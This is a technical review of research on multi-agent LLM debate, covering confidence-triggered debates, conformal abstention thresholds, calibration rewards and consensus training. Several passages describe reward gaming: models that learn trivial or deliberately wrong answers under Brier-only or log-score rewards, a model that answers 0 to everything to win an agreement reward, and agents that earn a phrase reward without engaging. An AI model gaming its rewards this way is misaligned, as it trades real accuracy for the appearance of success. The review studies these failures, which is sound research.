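A debate is worth holding when the first answer is probably wrong and the other agents are likely to correct it, which is true of only a small share of questions. Giving no answer is better when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the harm from a refusal. Uncertainty signals can guide both decisions, but they work badly when agents are sure of a wrong answer.

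*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) measured how often a debate changes the result. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions from six tests, and the researchers then held a debate on every question.

| Test | Debate corrected a wrong answer | Debate overturned a right answer | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 11.9% | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 4.2% | 88.9% |
| GSM8K | 19.1% | 14.0% | 66.9% |
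| OKVQA (images) | 4.9% | 3.4% | 91.7% |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 9.2% | 5.7% | 85.1% |
| ScienceQA (images) | 7.9% | 4.5% | 87.6% |

Debating used four to six times as many tokens as a single answer. On MedQA, that comes to about 64,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. A perfect trigger would start a debate only when the debate would correct an error. This would save most of the extra tokens and keep the right answers that debates overturn. On GSM8K, it would score 90.4%, compared with 76.4% for debating every question.

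### Debating when confidence is low

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) presents DOWN, a method that uses a confidence threshold to decide whether to hold a debate. One agent answers first, and the system measures its confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. (If a model does not reveal these, the system asks it to state its confidence.) If the confidence is above the threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three revise their answers after reading one another's answers and confidence scores, and a majority vote decides. A question takes one model call without a debate and six with one.

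The researchers tested five models on StrategyQA and on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and other long puzzles. These are the averages over the five models:

| Method | MuSR accuracy | Calls per question | StrategyQA accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.8% | 1 | 75.1% | 1 |
| Vote among nine answers | 53.1% | 9 | 74.8% | 9 |
| Debate on every question | 53.3% | 6 | 76.0% | 6 |
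| DOWN | 54.7% | 1.4 | 76.1% | 2.3 |

DOWN matched full debate with less than half the compute, but the debates it held added little. With Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA, removing them lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%, or one question out of 229. With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN got five more questions right than the single agent, but judging by its call count, it debated only about three. Some of the gain must therefore have come from different first answers, perhaps because the prompts differed.

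Raising the threshold can also make results worse. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, had models decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it, or does neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each option a probability. If the highest probability was below the threshold, two agents each argued for one of the top two options, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between them.

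| Debate when confidence is below | Share of cases debated | Mean F1 over the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Never debate | 0% | 0.562 |
| 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 |
| Always debate | 100% | 0.561 |

Debating the more confident cases undid the benefit of debating the doubtful ones. The improvement is small, and it is uncertain because the researchers picked the threshold on the test cases and much of the gain came from a category with only 42 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 0.578 without debate.

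*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* measures uncertainty only on the tokens of the final answer, because an average over the whole response can hide doubt about one important token. If any of those tokens has a low probability or a high entropy, a leader agent consults other agents one at a time and stops once its revised answer passes the check. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a full debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all three methods scored about 74%, so the adaptive method's only advantage was that it used fewer tokens.

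### Looking for signs of hesitation

Fan and colleagues' method, iMAD, uses a single agent's reasoning as well as its confidence. It prompts the agent to answer with reasons, argue against its own answer, and then give a final answer with a confidence for each side. A program extracts 41 features from the response, such as the length of the question, the stated confidences, and the number of words like "maybe" and "however". A small neural network turns these into a score $p$ between 0 and 1, and the system holds a debate if $p$ is below 0.7.

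The main part of the training penalty is

$$L = \begin{cases} -(1-p)^2 \ln p & \text{if the agent's answer is right} \\ -2p^2 \ln(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The loss is 3.73 when a wrong answer gets a score of 0.9, and 1.87 when a right answer gets a score of 0.1. This trains the network to avoid missed errors more strongly than unnecessary debates. Two further loss terms penalise poor calibration and scores that don't match the amount of hesitation in the text.

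The researchers trained the network on two other datasets and then applied it to the six tests without adjustment. The table averages their results with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81.1% | 1,324 |
| Vote among five answers | 82.2% | 7,626 |
| Debate on every question | 84.7% | 5,701 |
| DOWN, with a threshold of 0.8 | 82.3% | 1,833 |
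| iMAD | 86.4% | 2,053 |

iMAD used 64% fewer tokens than the full debate. (The 92% saving that the paper highlights is relative to a more expensive debate among five agents.) Most of its lead in accuracy came from GSM8K, where it scored 84.8% against the full debate's 76.4%. On the other five tests, it averaged 86.7% and the full debate 86.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DOWN, whose designers tune the threshold on labelled questions.

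The network's training labels record only whether the first answer was right, but the decision to hold a debate should depend on whether the debate would correct a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction for agents on long tasks, between the chance of failure and the difference that stepping in would make. On GSM8K, iMAD still separated the two kinds of error, holding debates on 85% of the errors that a debate would correct and only 28% of those that a debate would leave wrong. Training on the outcomes of actual debates might improve this further, but it would require running a debate for every training question.

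### When the agent is confident and wrong

A model can be confidently wrong without setting off any of the triggers described so far. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* reports a check of 2,000 answers to competition mathematics problems. When every token in the final answer had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. A trigger based on token probabilities would skip the debate on all of these high-probability answers, including the 14.5% that were wrong.

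Written signs of hesitation help with only some of these cases. On MMLU, iMAD skipped about half of the debates that would have corrected an error. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and show few signs of doubt. Across the six tests, the missed corrections made up 2.2% to 4.9% of all questions.

Another option is to ask a second agent and debate only if the answers differ, as ReConcile does. This can catch a confident mistake, but it requires at least two answers to every question. It also fails when both agents make the same mistake, which is common even among models from different companies.

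### How the agents disagree

After a vote or a debate, a system still has to decide whether to trust the result. A vote count is a crude guide, because it treats every 3–2 split alike. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, estimates whether the majority is right from how the agents disagree. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answer each question under different instructions, such as to act as a devil's advocate. If they disagree, the same model reads all five answers and rates:

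- how much of the evidence both sides share
- how much new information the minority brings
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides diverge early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression combines these ratings $f_k$ with the majority's share of the votes, $v$, to estimate the probability that the majority is right:

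$$q = \sigma\Big(b + w_0 v + \sum_k w_k f_k\Big)$$

The weights come from questions with known answers. On closely split StrategyQA questions, the majority was right 60% of the time when the two sides shared most of their evidence and diverged late. When they shared little evidence, the majority was right on only two of eight questions, but eight questions are too few to prove much. On closely split MMLU questions, the majority was right 17.9% of the time in the group with the lowest estimates and 84.6% in the group with the highest.

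Jiang tested the method on 2,750 questions from four tests:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| The model reads all five answers, then gives its own answer and confidence | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| DiscoUQ | 0.802 | 0.036 |

DiscoUQ improves modestly on the vote share in AUROC. It reduces calibration error much more, but it was fitted to known answers and the vote share was not. Rescaling the vote share on the same labelled questions would have been a fairer comparison.

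DiscoUQ needs hundreds of labelled questions, though they need not come from the same test. Jiang trained it on three tests and applied it to the fourth, and the mean AUROC stayed at 0.802. This check did not cover calibration, which is more likely to worsen when the subject changes. The method also has almost no information to use when all five agents agree, because it then sets the ratings to default values.

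Better confidence estimates let a system answer more questions at a given accuracy. On MMLU, DiscoUQ could answer 66% of the questions while staying at least 95% accurate, compared with 40% for the vote share. The model that read all five answers could answer 91%, despite its lower AUROC on that test, because it could reject the majority's answer. DiscoUQ only estimates how far to trust that answer and can't correct it.

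### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Even a good confidence score leaves open where to put the cut-off. Conformal methods use questions with known answers to choose one that limits how often the system gives a wrong answer. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, apply this to votes among 16 answers from one model. Another model can grade the reasoning behind each answer, and the grade sets the weight $w_j$ of its vote. The system's confidence is the winning answer's share of the total weight:

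$$\nu = \frac{\sum_{j:\,a_j=\hat a} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The system answers if $\nu$ is above a threshold $\lambda$ and refuses otherwise. To set the threshold, an engineer runs the system on $n$ labelled questions and picks the largest acceptable rate of wrong answers, $\alpha$. If $W(\lambda)$ is the number of labelled questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold $\lambda$, the rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

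$$\frac{W(\lambda)}{n} \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

Suppose the vote gets 30 of 40 labelled questions right, and the limit is 10%. The six highest vote shares among the 10 wrong answers are 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.55. The right side of the inequality is 0.0775, which allows three wrong answers out of 40.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Refusals | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
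|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.55 | 28 | 5 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 0.64 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 10.0% |
| **0.72** | **24** | **3** | **13** | **7.5%** |
| 0.81 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 5.0% |

The threshold is therefore 0.72. A new question with a vote share of 0.80 gets an answer, and one with 0.70 does not.

The rule allows only three errors among the 40 labelled questions, even though four would be exactly 10%, because the new question might also be answered wrongly. If it were, three earlier errors would become 4 out of 41, or 9.8%, while four would become 5 out of 41, or 12.2%. The proof assumes that the 41 questions are in random order, so each was equally likely to be the new one. If at most 10% of the 41 are answered wrongly, the chance that the new one is answered wrongly is at most 10%.

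The guarantee limits the chance that the system answers and is wrong, measured across all questions, including those it doesn't answer. With a limit of 10%, a system that answers only a fifth of the questions could therefore get half of its answers wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions. When Gu and colleagues set a 5% limit for Qwen3-14B on the MATH problems, the error rate averaged 5.0% over 20 random splits of the data but exceeded 5% in nine of them.

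A useless confidence score would still satisfy the guarantee, since refusing every question keeps the error rate at zero. For refusals to raise accuracy, right answers must pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. If $p$ is the accuracy without refusals, $S_R$ and $S_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that pass, and $Y$ is the share of questions answered, the gain in accuracy is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(S_R - S_W)}{Y}.$$

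In the example, the gain is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.675 = 0.139, which raises accuracy on the answered questions from 75% to 89%. In the experiments, a small DeepSeek model scored 82.3% on GSM8K with a plain vote and 87.4% with a weighted one. With a 10% limit, it answered 95% of the questions and got 90.1% of those right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, right and wrong answers had similar vote shares, and refusing questions helped little.

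These votes all came from one model, but the proof requires only a fixed procedure that produces an answer and a confidence, so the same rule should work for a group of different models. If the models shared mistakes, the guarantee would still hold, but the group would have to refuse more questions.

No threshold can remove unanimous mistakes without refusing every question. On 35 of 1,300 MATH problems, Qwen3-14B gave the same answer all 16 times and the grader marked it wrong. With a 2% error limit and 200 labelled problems, the rule allows three errors, but those 200 problems would typically include about five of these unanimous cases. The system refused every question in 90% of the splits. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct, but the grader had rejected them for reasons such as being written as −1/4 instead of −0.25. A strict limit therefore requires very accurate labels.

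### When new questions differ from the old ones

The proof fails if new questions are harder than the labelled ones or if confidence behaves differently on them. Gu and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on grade-school problems from GSM8K and applying them to the harder MATH problems. With a 5% limit on errors, Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, answered 90% of the MATH problems and gave wrong answers to 34% of the full set. When the threshold was set on MATH instead, it was so strict that the model refused every GSM8K problem. Qwen3-1.7B, which was about equally accurate on both tests, stayed close to the limit in both directions, with error rates of 4.3% and 5.9%.

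Resetting the threshold with 25 labelled questions from the new test brought errors back under control, but the models answered fewer questions. The rule needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled questions, which is 19 for a 5% limit. With fewer, the system answers no questions.

Adding a debate, like changing the questions, shifts the vote shares. Agents tend to converge as they argue, which raises the winning answer's share whether or not it is right. A threshold set on votes from before the debate would then accept too many wrong answers, so it has to be set on labelled questions that have gone through the same debate as the new ones.

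### Comparing the costs

A limit on errors is useful only if someone can say what the limit should be, and that depends on what each outcome costs. If a wrong answer costs $L$, a refusal costs $r$, and a right answer costs nothing, the system should answer when $(1-q)L < r$, or

$$q > 1 - \frac{r}{L},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the answer is right. If a mistake costs twice as much as a refusal, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake costs ten times as much, it should be more than 90% sure. This rule needs a calibrated probability for each question, which DiscoUQ tries to provide. A vote share is not such a probability, but an engineer can still compare the total cost of different thresholds on labelled questions. For the 40 questions in the example, with a refusal costing 1:

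| Threshold | Total cost if a mistake costs 2 | If a mistake costs 4 | If a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.55 | **17** | 27 | 57 |
| 0.64 | 18 | 26 | 50 |
| 0.72 | 19 | **25** | 43 |
| 0.81 | 22 | 26 | **38** |

The conformal threshold of 0.72 is the best of these only if a mistake is between three and five times as bad as a refusal. The 10% limit would be too strict for a trivia game and too loose for a hospital choosing a cancer drug, where a refusal takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time and a mistake could lead to the wrong treatment.

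On hard problems, keeping the error rate low can mean refusing often and losing some right answers. Qwen3-8B answered 53% of the hardest MATH problems correctly with a weighted vote and no refusals. With a 5% error limit, it refused 55% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 47% of all problems to 5%, but right answers also fell, from 53% to 41%. By the same rule, the limit is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a refusal.

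## Does it help to train models to state and use confidence?

Training can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely, with little loss of accuracy. There is weaker evidence that it also teaches agents to use one another's confidence better. In the most direct comparison, training with a confidence reward beat similar training without one by an average of about two percentage points for one small model and just under one for another.

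An agent can state its own confidence accurately and still ignore the confidence scores it reads from other agents. In DebUnc, agents made little use of the scores in their prompts, even when those scores came from an answer key.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and always stating 100% confidence doesn't reduce the reward.

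Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2.$$

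The second term subtracts the Brier score, whose expected value is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$ if the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is therefore

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The bonus for a right answer does not depend on $q$, so the best report is still $q = p$, as under the Brier score alone. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A model that reports $q = p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so giving the answer most likely to be right also maximizes its expected reward.

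The bonus for a right answer is essential. Without it, a model that honestly states its confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. If the model is 60% sure of its best answer, giving that answer earns −0.24 on average, while giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

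A logarithmic reward replaces the Brier term with $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Its expected value, $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, is also highest at $q = p$. But the log penalty has no upper limit, and a fixed bonus for right answers cannot always outweigh it. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model, with a bonus of 1:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Bonus and Brier score | Bonus and log score |
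|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the log score gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. On factual questions the log score did not cause a collapse, and accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier score. The risk of collapse seems to depend on how often the model is unsure.

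### What RLCR changed

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with no paragraphs removed and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science.

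| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone produced a model whose confidence was nearly always above 0.9 and did not indicate which answers were right. RLCR corrected most of this problem on HotpotQA and about half of it elsewhere. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis of its doubts as the RLCR model lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

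RLCR improved ranking less clearly than it improved calibration. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. Using labelled questions to rescale those probabilities might have worked about as well as RLCR, without any new training. On the other six tests, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60, so RLCR's advantage in ranking was on unfamiliar subjects. Calibration also improved less for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

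Damani and colleagues then used the RLCR model's stated confidence to weight votes among its repeated answers. Averaged over seven tests, the weighted vote beat both a plain majority vote and taking the most confident answer.

### Training on the steps of the reasoning

RLCR rewards calibration, but a weighted vote depends on how well confidence ranks answers to the same question. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), a method intended to improve this ranking. It uses confidence at several points within one chain of reasoning.

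During training, the system cuts off the model's reasoning at each point and makes it answer at once, four times. The share of right answers shows how far the reasoning has got. A small network called a probe reads the model's internal activations at that point and predicts this share. The reward compares the probe's average prediction at good points, where at least half of the forced answers are right, with its average at bad points:

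$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar C_{\text{good}} - \bar C_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

Here $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 or −1 for the final answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the probe gives 0.3 and 0.4 at two bad points and 0.7 and 0.8 at two good ones, the gap is 0.40, which adds 0.04 to the reward.

This gap is not a proper scoring rule, since it is largest when the probe outputs exactly 1 and 0. But the language model doesn't set the probe's outputs. The probe is trained separately with the log score, which is safe here because the probe doesn't help produce the answer. The language model can raise its reward only by reasoning in a way that makes good and bad points easier for the probe to tell apart.

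The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy over the tests in the voting comparison:

| Training | One answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |

RLCM and the model trained only on correctness were almost equally accurate on single answers, but weighting votes by confidence added 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for the other model. RLCM led the weighted vote by 2.5 points. More than half of that lead was already present in the plain vote, so better confidence explains only part of it.

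With RLCR, weighting lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stated scores, which cluster on a few values and so hardly distinguish one answer from another. However, the mean confidence of 0.23 they describe cannot come from the same answers as their main results on five mathematics tests, where the calibration error consists entirely of overconfidence, which implies a mean of about 0.80.

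A further comparison used the same kind of probe for every version. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, calibration error was 0.224 with a Brier penalty on the final answer. Applying the penalty at intermediate points instead cut the error to 0.064, and replacing the penalty with the confidence gap cut it to 0.061. On the 2025 problems, the three errors were 0.317, 0.171 and 0.123. Most of the improvement came from checking confidence during the reasoning, and using the gap added a smaller amount.

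### Teaching agents to read confidence

Neither method trains an agent to use another agent's confidence. Zhu and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that debate helps when confidence tracks correctness, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both to state their own confidence and to use that of other agents.

In the first stage, the model learns to state a confidence from 0 to 10. It imitates up to 5,000 examples in which the confidence comes from agreement among repeated answers, then undergoes reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward on 10,000 difficult questions. An earlier attempt with ordinary questions failed because the model usually answered correctly with a confidence of 10, so its attempts earned similar rewards and training had little to reinforce. The researchers then switched to questions that the model got right about half the time.

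On hard questions, this stage lowered Qwen's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.153 and raised its AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.167, and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.763. Both models' accuracy rose by about one point, so they evidently did not learn to give wrong answers on purpose, even though the reward formula for this stage covers only confidence.

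In the second stage, the model reads other agents' answers, reasons and confidences, then revises its own answer and confidence. The reward gives correctness a weight of 10 and accurate confidence a weight of 3. The heavier weight on correctness reduces the risk that the log score will reward deliberately wrong answers. Without further rescaling, a deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward only if the best available answer had less than about a 9% chance of being right, compared with 65% under equal weights.

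At first the agents learned to ignore one another and write only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added another reward, weighted at 5, for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". An agent can earn this reward by using such phrases without considering what the others wrote.

### Starting from different answers

The researchers also changed how a debate begins. The system draws ten answers and keeps five that include as many different answers as possible, rather than drawing five at random. Suppose six of the ten are A, three are B and one is C. A random five would include C half the time, while the new selection always does. This gives the agents a chance to settle on C if it is right, but may leave A with fewer votes if A is right, so the method helps only if agents can recognise a good answer.

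This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Sampling with more randomness did not work. When the researchers raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, Qwen varied its reasoning and wording, and sometimes its language, but gave no more distinct answers.

In the tests, five copies of one model debated for five rounds, and an unweighted majority vote decided the result. Confidence could therefore matter only through its effect on what the agents wrote. These are the averages over six tests:

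| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse starts | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse starts, trained without a confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse starts and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat the majority vote by about two points for each model. It also beat the vote on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, two science tests not used in training. But the vote used only five answers, while the diverse starts alone required ten. A vote among ten answers, or among as many as the whole debate generated, would have been a fairer comparison.

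Diverse starts accounted for much of the gain over ordinary debate. Without any training, they raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.6 points. After confidence training, diverse starts added only half a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

### Was it the confidence or the training?

Agents might improve simply because they practise combining answers. To test this, the version without a confidence reward trains the model to pick the best answer from the others' responses and rewards only that choice. With diverse starts, confidence training did better than this version in 15 of 16 comparisons, across two models and eight sets of questions (the six tests, plus two MMLU subjects counted again separately).

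Many of these differences are very small, and the results have no margins of error. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 93.2% when trained with a confidence reward and 89.3% when trained without one, while Llama scored 89.0% and 89.1%. Qwen's advantage looks larger because training without the confidence reward made it worse than the untrained agents. Compared with untrained agents, confidence training added 1.1 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

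Zhu and colleagues ran the control only with diverse starts, and it beat confidence training with ordinary starts in five of the 16 comparisons. This contradicts their further conclusion that confidence training performs best on every test even without diverse starts.

Better results don't prove that the agents used the confidence scores. In another test, the researchers gave trained and untrained agents the same first answers, and the trained agents corrected more mistakes and kept more right answers, but they may have done so by judging arguments better. In the published example, five agents discuss which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon. Two answer waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3, two answer full Moon, with 3 each, and one answers third quarter, with 2. One of the full-Moon agents switches to third quarter, the correct answer, and raises its confidence to 8. It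 praises the other agent's reasoning and never mentions the scores, which favored keeping its first answer. Running the trained agents again with their scores shuffled would show how much the scores contribute.

A system can also judge agents by their record instead of by what they say about themselves. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent retrieves past debates that resemble the current one and checks how often a given peer was right. If the peer's record is good enough, the system marks that peer's answer as high confidence. This requires a store of earlier debates with known answers, and new kinds of questions may have no close match in it.

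### Training agents to disagree less

*The Value of Variance*, by Tang and colleagues, trains agents to reduce their uncertainty as a group. It measures three things:

- within each agent, how often it changes its answer from one round to the next
- between agents, the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over all rounds
- in the final output, the average of the entropy of the last answers, whether any agent still dissents, and the share of agents whose removal would change the result

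These measures were informative before training. In debates on GSM8K, final-output uncertainty averaged 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right.

The training turns each measure into a reward, by subtracting it from 1, and adds a fourth reward when the majority answer is correct:

$$R_i = \alpha_i\,r_{\text{stable}} + \beta_i\,r_{\text{agree}} + \gamma_i\,r_{\text{final}} + \lambda_i\,r_{\text{correct}}$$

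An agent $i$ that was more uncertain in a trial run gets larger weights $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ and a smaller weight $\lambda_i$, so agreement counts for more and correctness for less for that agent.

Three of the four rewards do not depend on the truth. The table applies the published formulas to five agents over five rounds of debate, with every weight set to 1:

| What happens | Stable | Agree | Final | Correct | Total |
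|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are right throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| One agent is right at first and persuades the rest in the first round | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |
| All agents give the same wrong answer throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Three are right, two are wrong and nobody moves | 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.74 |

The reward is highest when the models all agree on the right answer. But it is higher when they all agree on a wrong answer than when they stay split and the right answer wins the vote. A larger weight on correctness would reverse the order of those last two outcomes.

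### If agreement is the only reward

Some experiments train a single model without a reward for being correct. The model samples many answers to a question and is rewarded for each one that matches the most common answer. This can help at first, because the majority is usually more accurate than one sample. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that such a reward drives the model towards its own most likely answer, whether or not it is right.

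In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the agreement reward eventually jumped while accuracy on new questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how a model can earn that reward. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to a question about how to prepare a sucrose solution and to another about the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the right results, but every sample ended in 0 and therefore earned full reward.

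Milder versions of the problem are common. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose much faster when the reward was based on a majority vote than when it was based on true answers. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) found that performance on competition mathematics improved early in training, then declined severely. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards in one training run and found that most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, even late in training.

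*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains why majority-vote rewards can still work nearly as well as true rewards in some settings. Training averages over a batch of questions, so errors in the votes can partly cancel out unless they push the model in a common direction. A habit of answering 0 to every question would push it that way, and a misconception that affects many questions plausibly would too.

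### What the debate tests show

Tang and colleagues keep the reward for correctness, and their agents did not collapse. The main tests used five different open models, including Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Scout and Phi-4:

| Test | Debate without training | Debate after training | Final uncertainty before | Final uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 92.3% | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% | 88.7% | 0.235 | 0.068 |
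| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 91.5% | 0.225 | 0.052 |

Two older methods for training groups of agents reached only 73.6% and 75.8% on GSM8K. Tang and colleagues had adapted the first method to favour consensus, and they suggest that it can still settle on a wrong answer.

The gains are hard to interpret because the starting score, 68.4% on grade-school problems, is very low for these models. Choi and colleagues found that a plain vote among five copies of the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.0%, higher than the trained debate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a debate that was going badly. The results also conflict with one another. The gains in the table average 19.0 points, but when questions were grouped by initial uncertainty, no group gained more than 18.3.

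Removing any one of the three uncertainty rewards lowered accuracy on GSM8K, to between 84.8% and 88.2%, which suggests that each contributes something beyond the reward for correctness. But no version used the reward for correctness alone, so the results don't show how much the uncertainty rewards contribute in combination. Every version also included the reward for correctness, so the results don't show whether these agents would converge on errors without it.

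The researchers do not count unanimous mistakes, but in one case their averages are enough to calculate a minimum. With three agents on GSM8K, the trained group was wrong on 15.4% of questions, and its final uncertainty averaged 0.078. By the formula in the appendix, any split among three final answers has an uncertainty of at least 0.64, if the entropy is scaled to the number of different answers given. At most 12.2% of the debates can then have ended in a split, so the group must have been unanimously wrong on at least 3.2% of all questions. This doesn't show that training made such errors more common, because the untrained group's figures give no useful minimum to compare.

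Tang and colleagues also tested whether a bad agent could exploit the preference for agreement, by making some agents give plausible answers with hidden errors. With one bad agent among five, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12.7 points with training and 13.5 points without it, so training gave almost no extra protection. On the other two tests, training roughly halved the loss. With three bad agents, the trained group still scored 56.2% on GSM8K, compared with 9.4% for the untrained group. The trained agents were evidently not just following the majority, at least when the majority's errors came from an attack. Mistakes that all five models make on their own are harder to correct, because no agent starts with the right answer.

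## How do trained judges and selectors compare with uncertainty signals?

Trained selectors and combiners have beaten plain majority votes by roughly four to eight percentage points. Those comparisons did not include votes weighted by calibrated confidence, so it is still unclear which approach is more accurate. Training a selector or combiner took thousands of questions with known answers, while calibration can work with tens or hundreds. Training on a majority's verdict or a judge's approval needs fewer known answers or none, but it can teach models to give convincing wrong answers.

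### A selector for three models

Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small selector to choose among the answers of three open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The three models themselves stay unchanged. For each answer, a program computes a few hundred features, which include:

- how close the answer is in meaning to the other two
- the length of the response and the presence of words such as "therefore"
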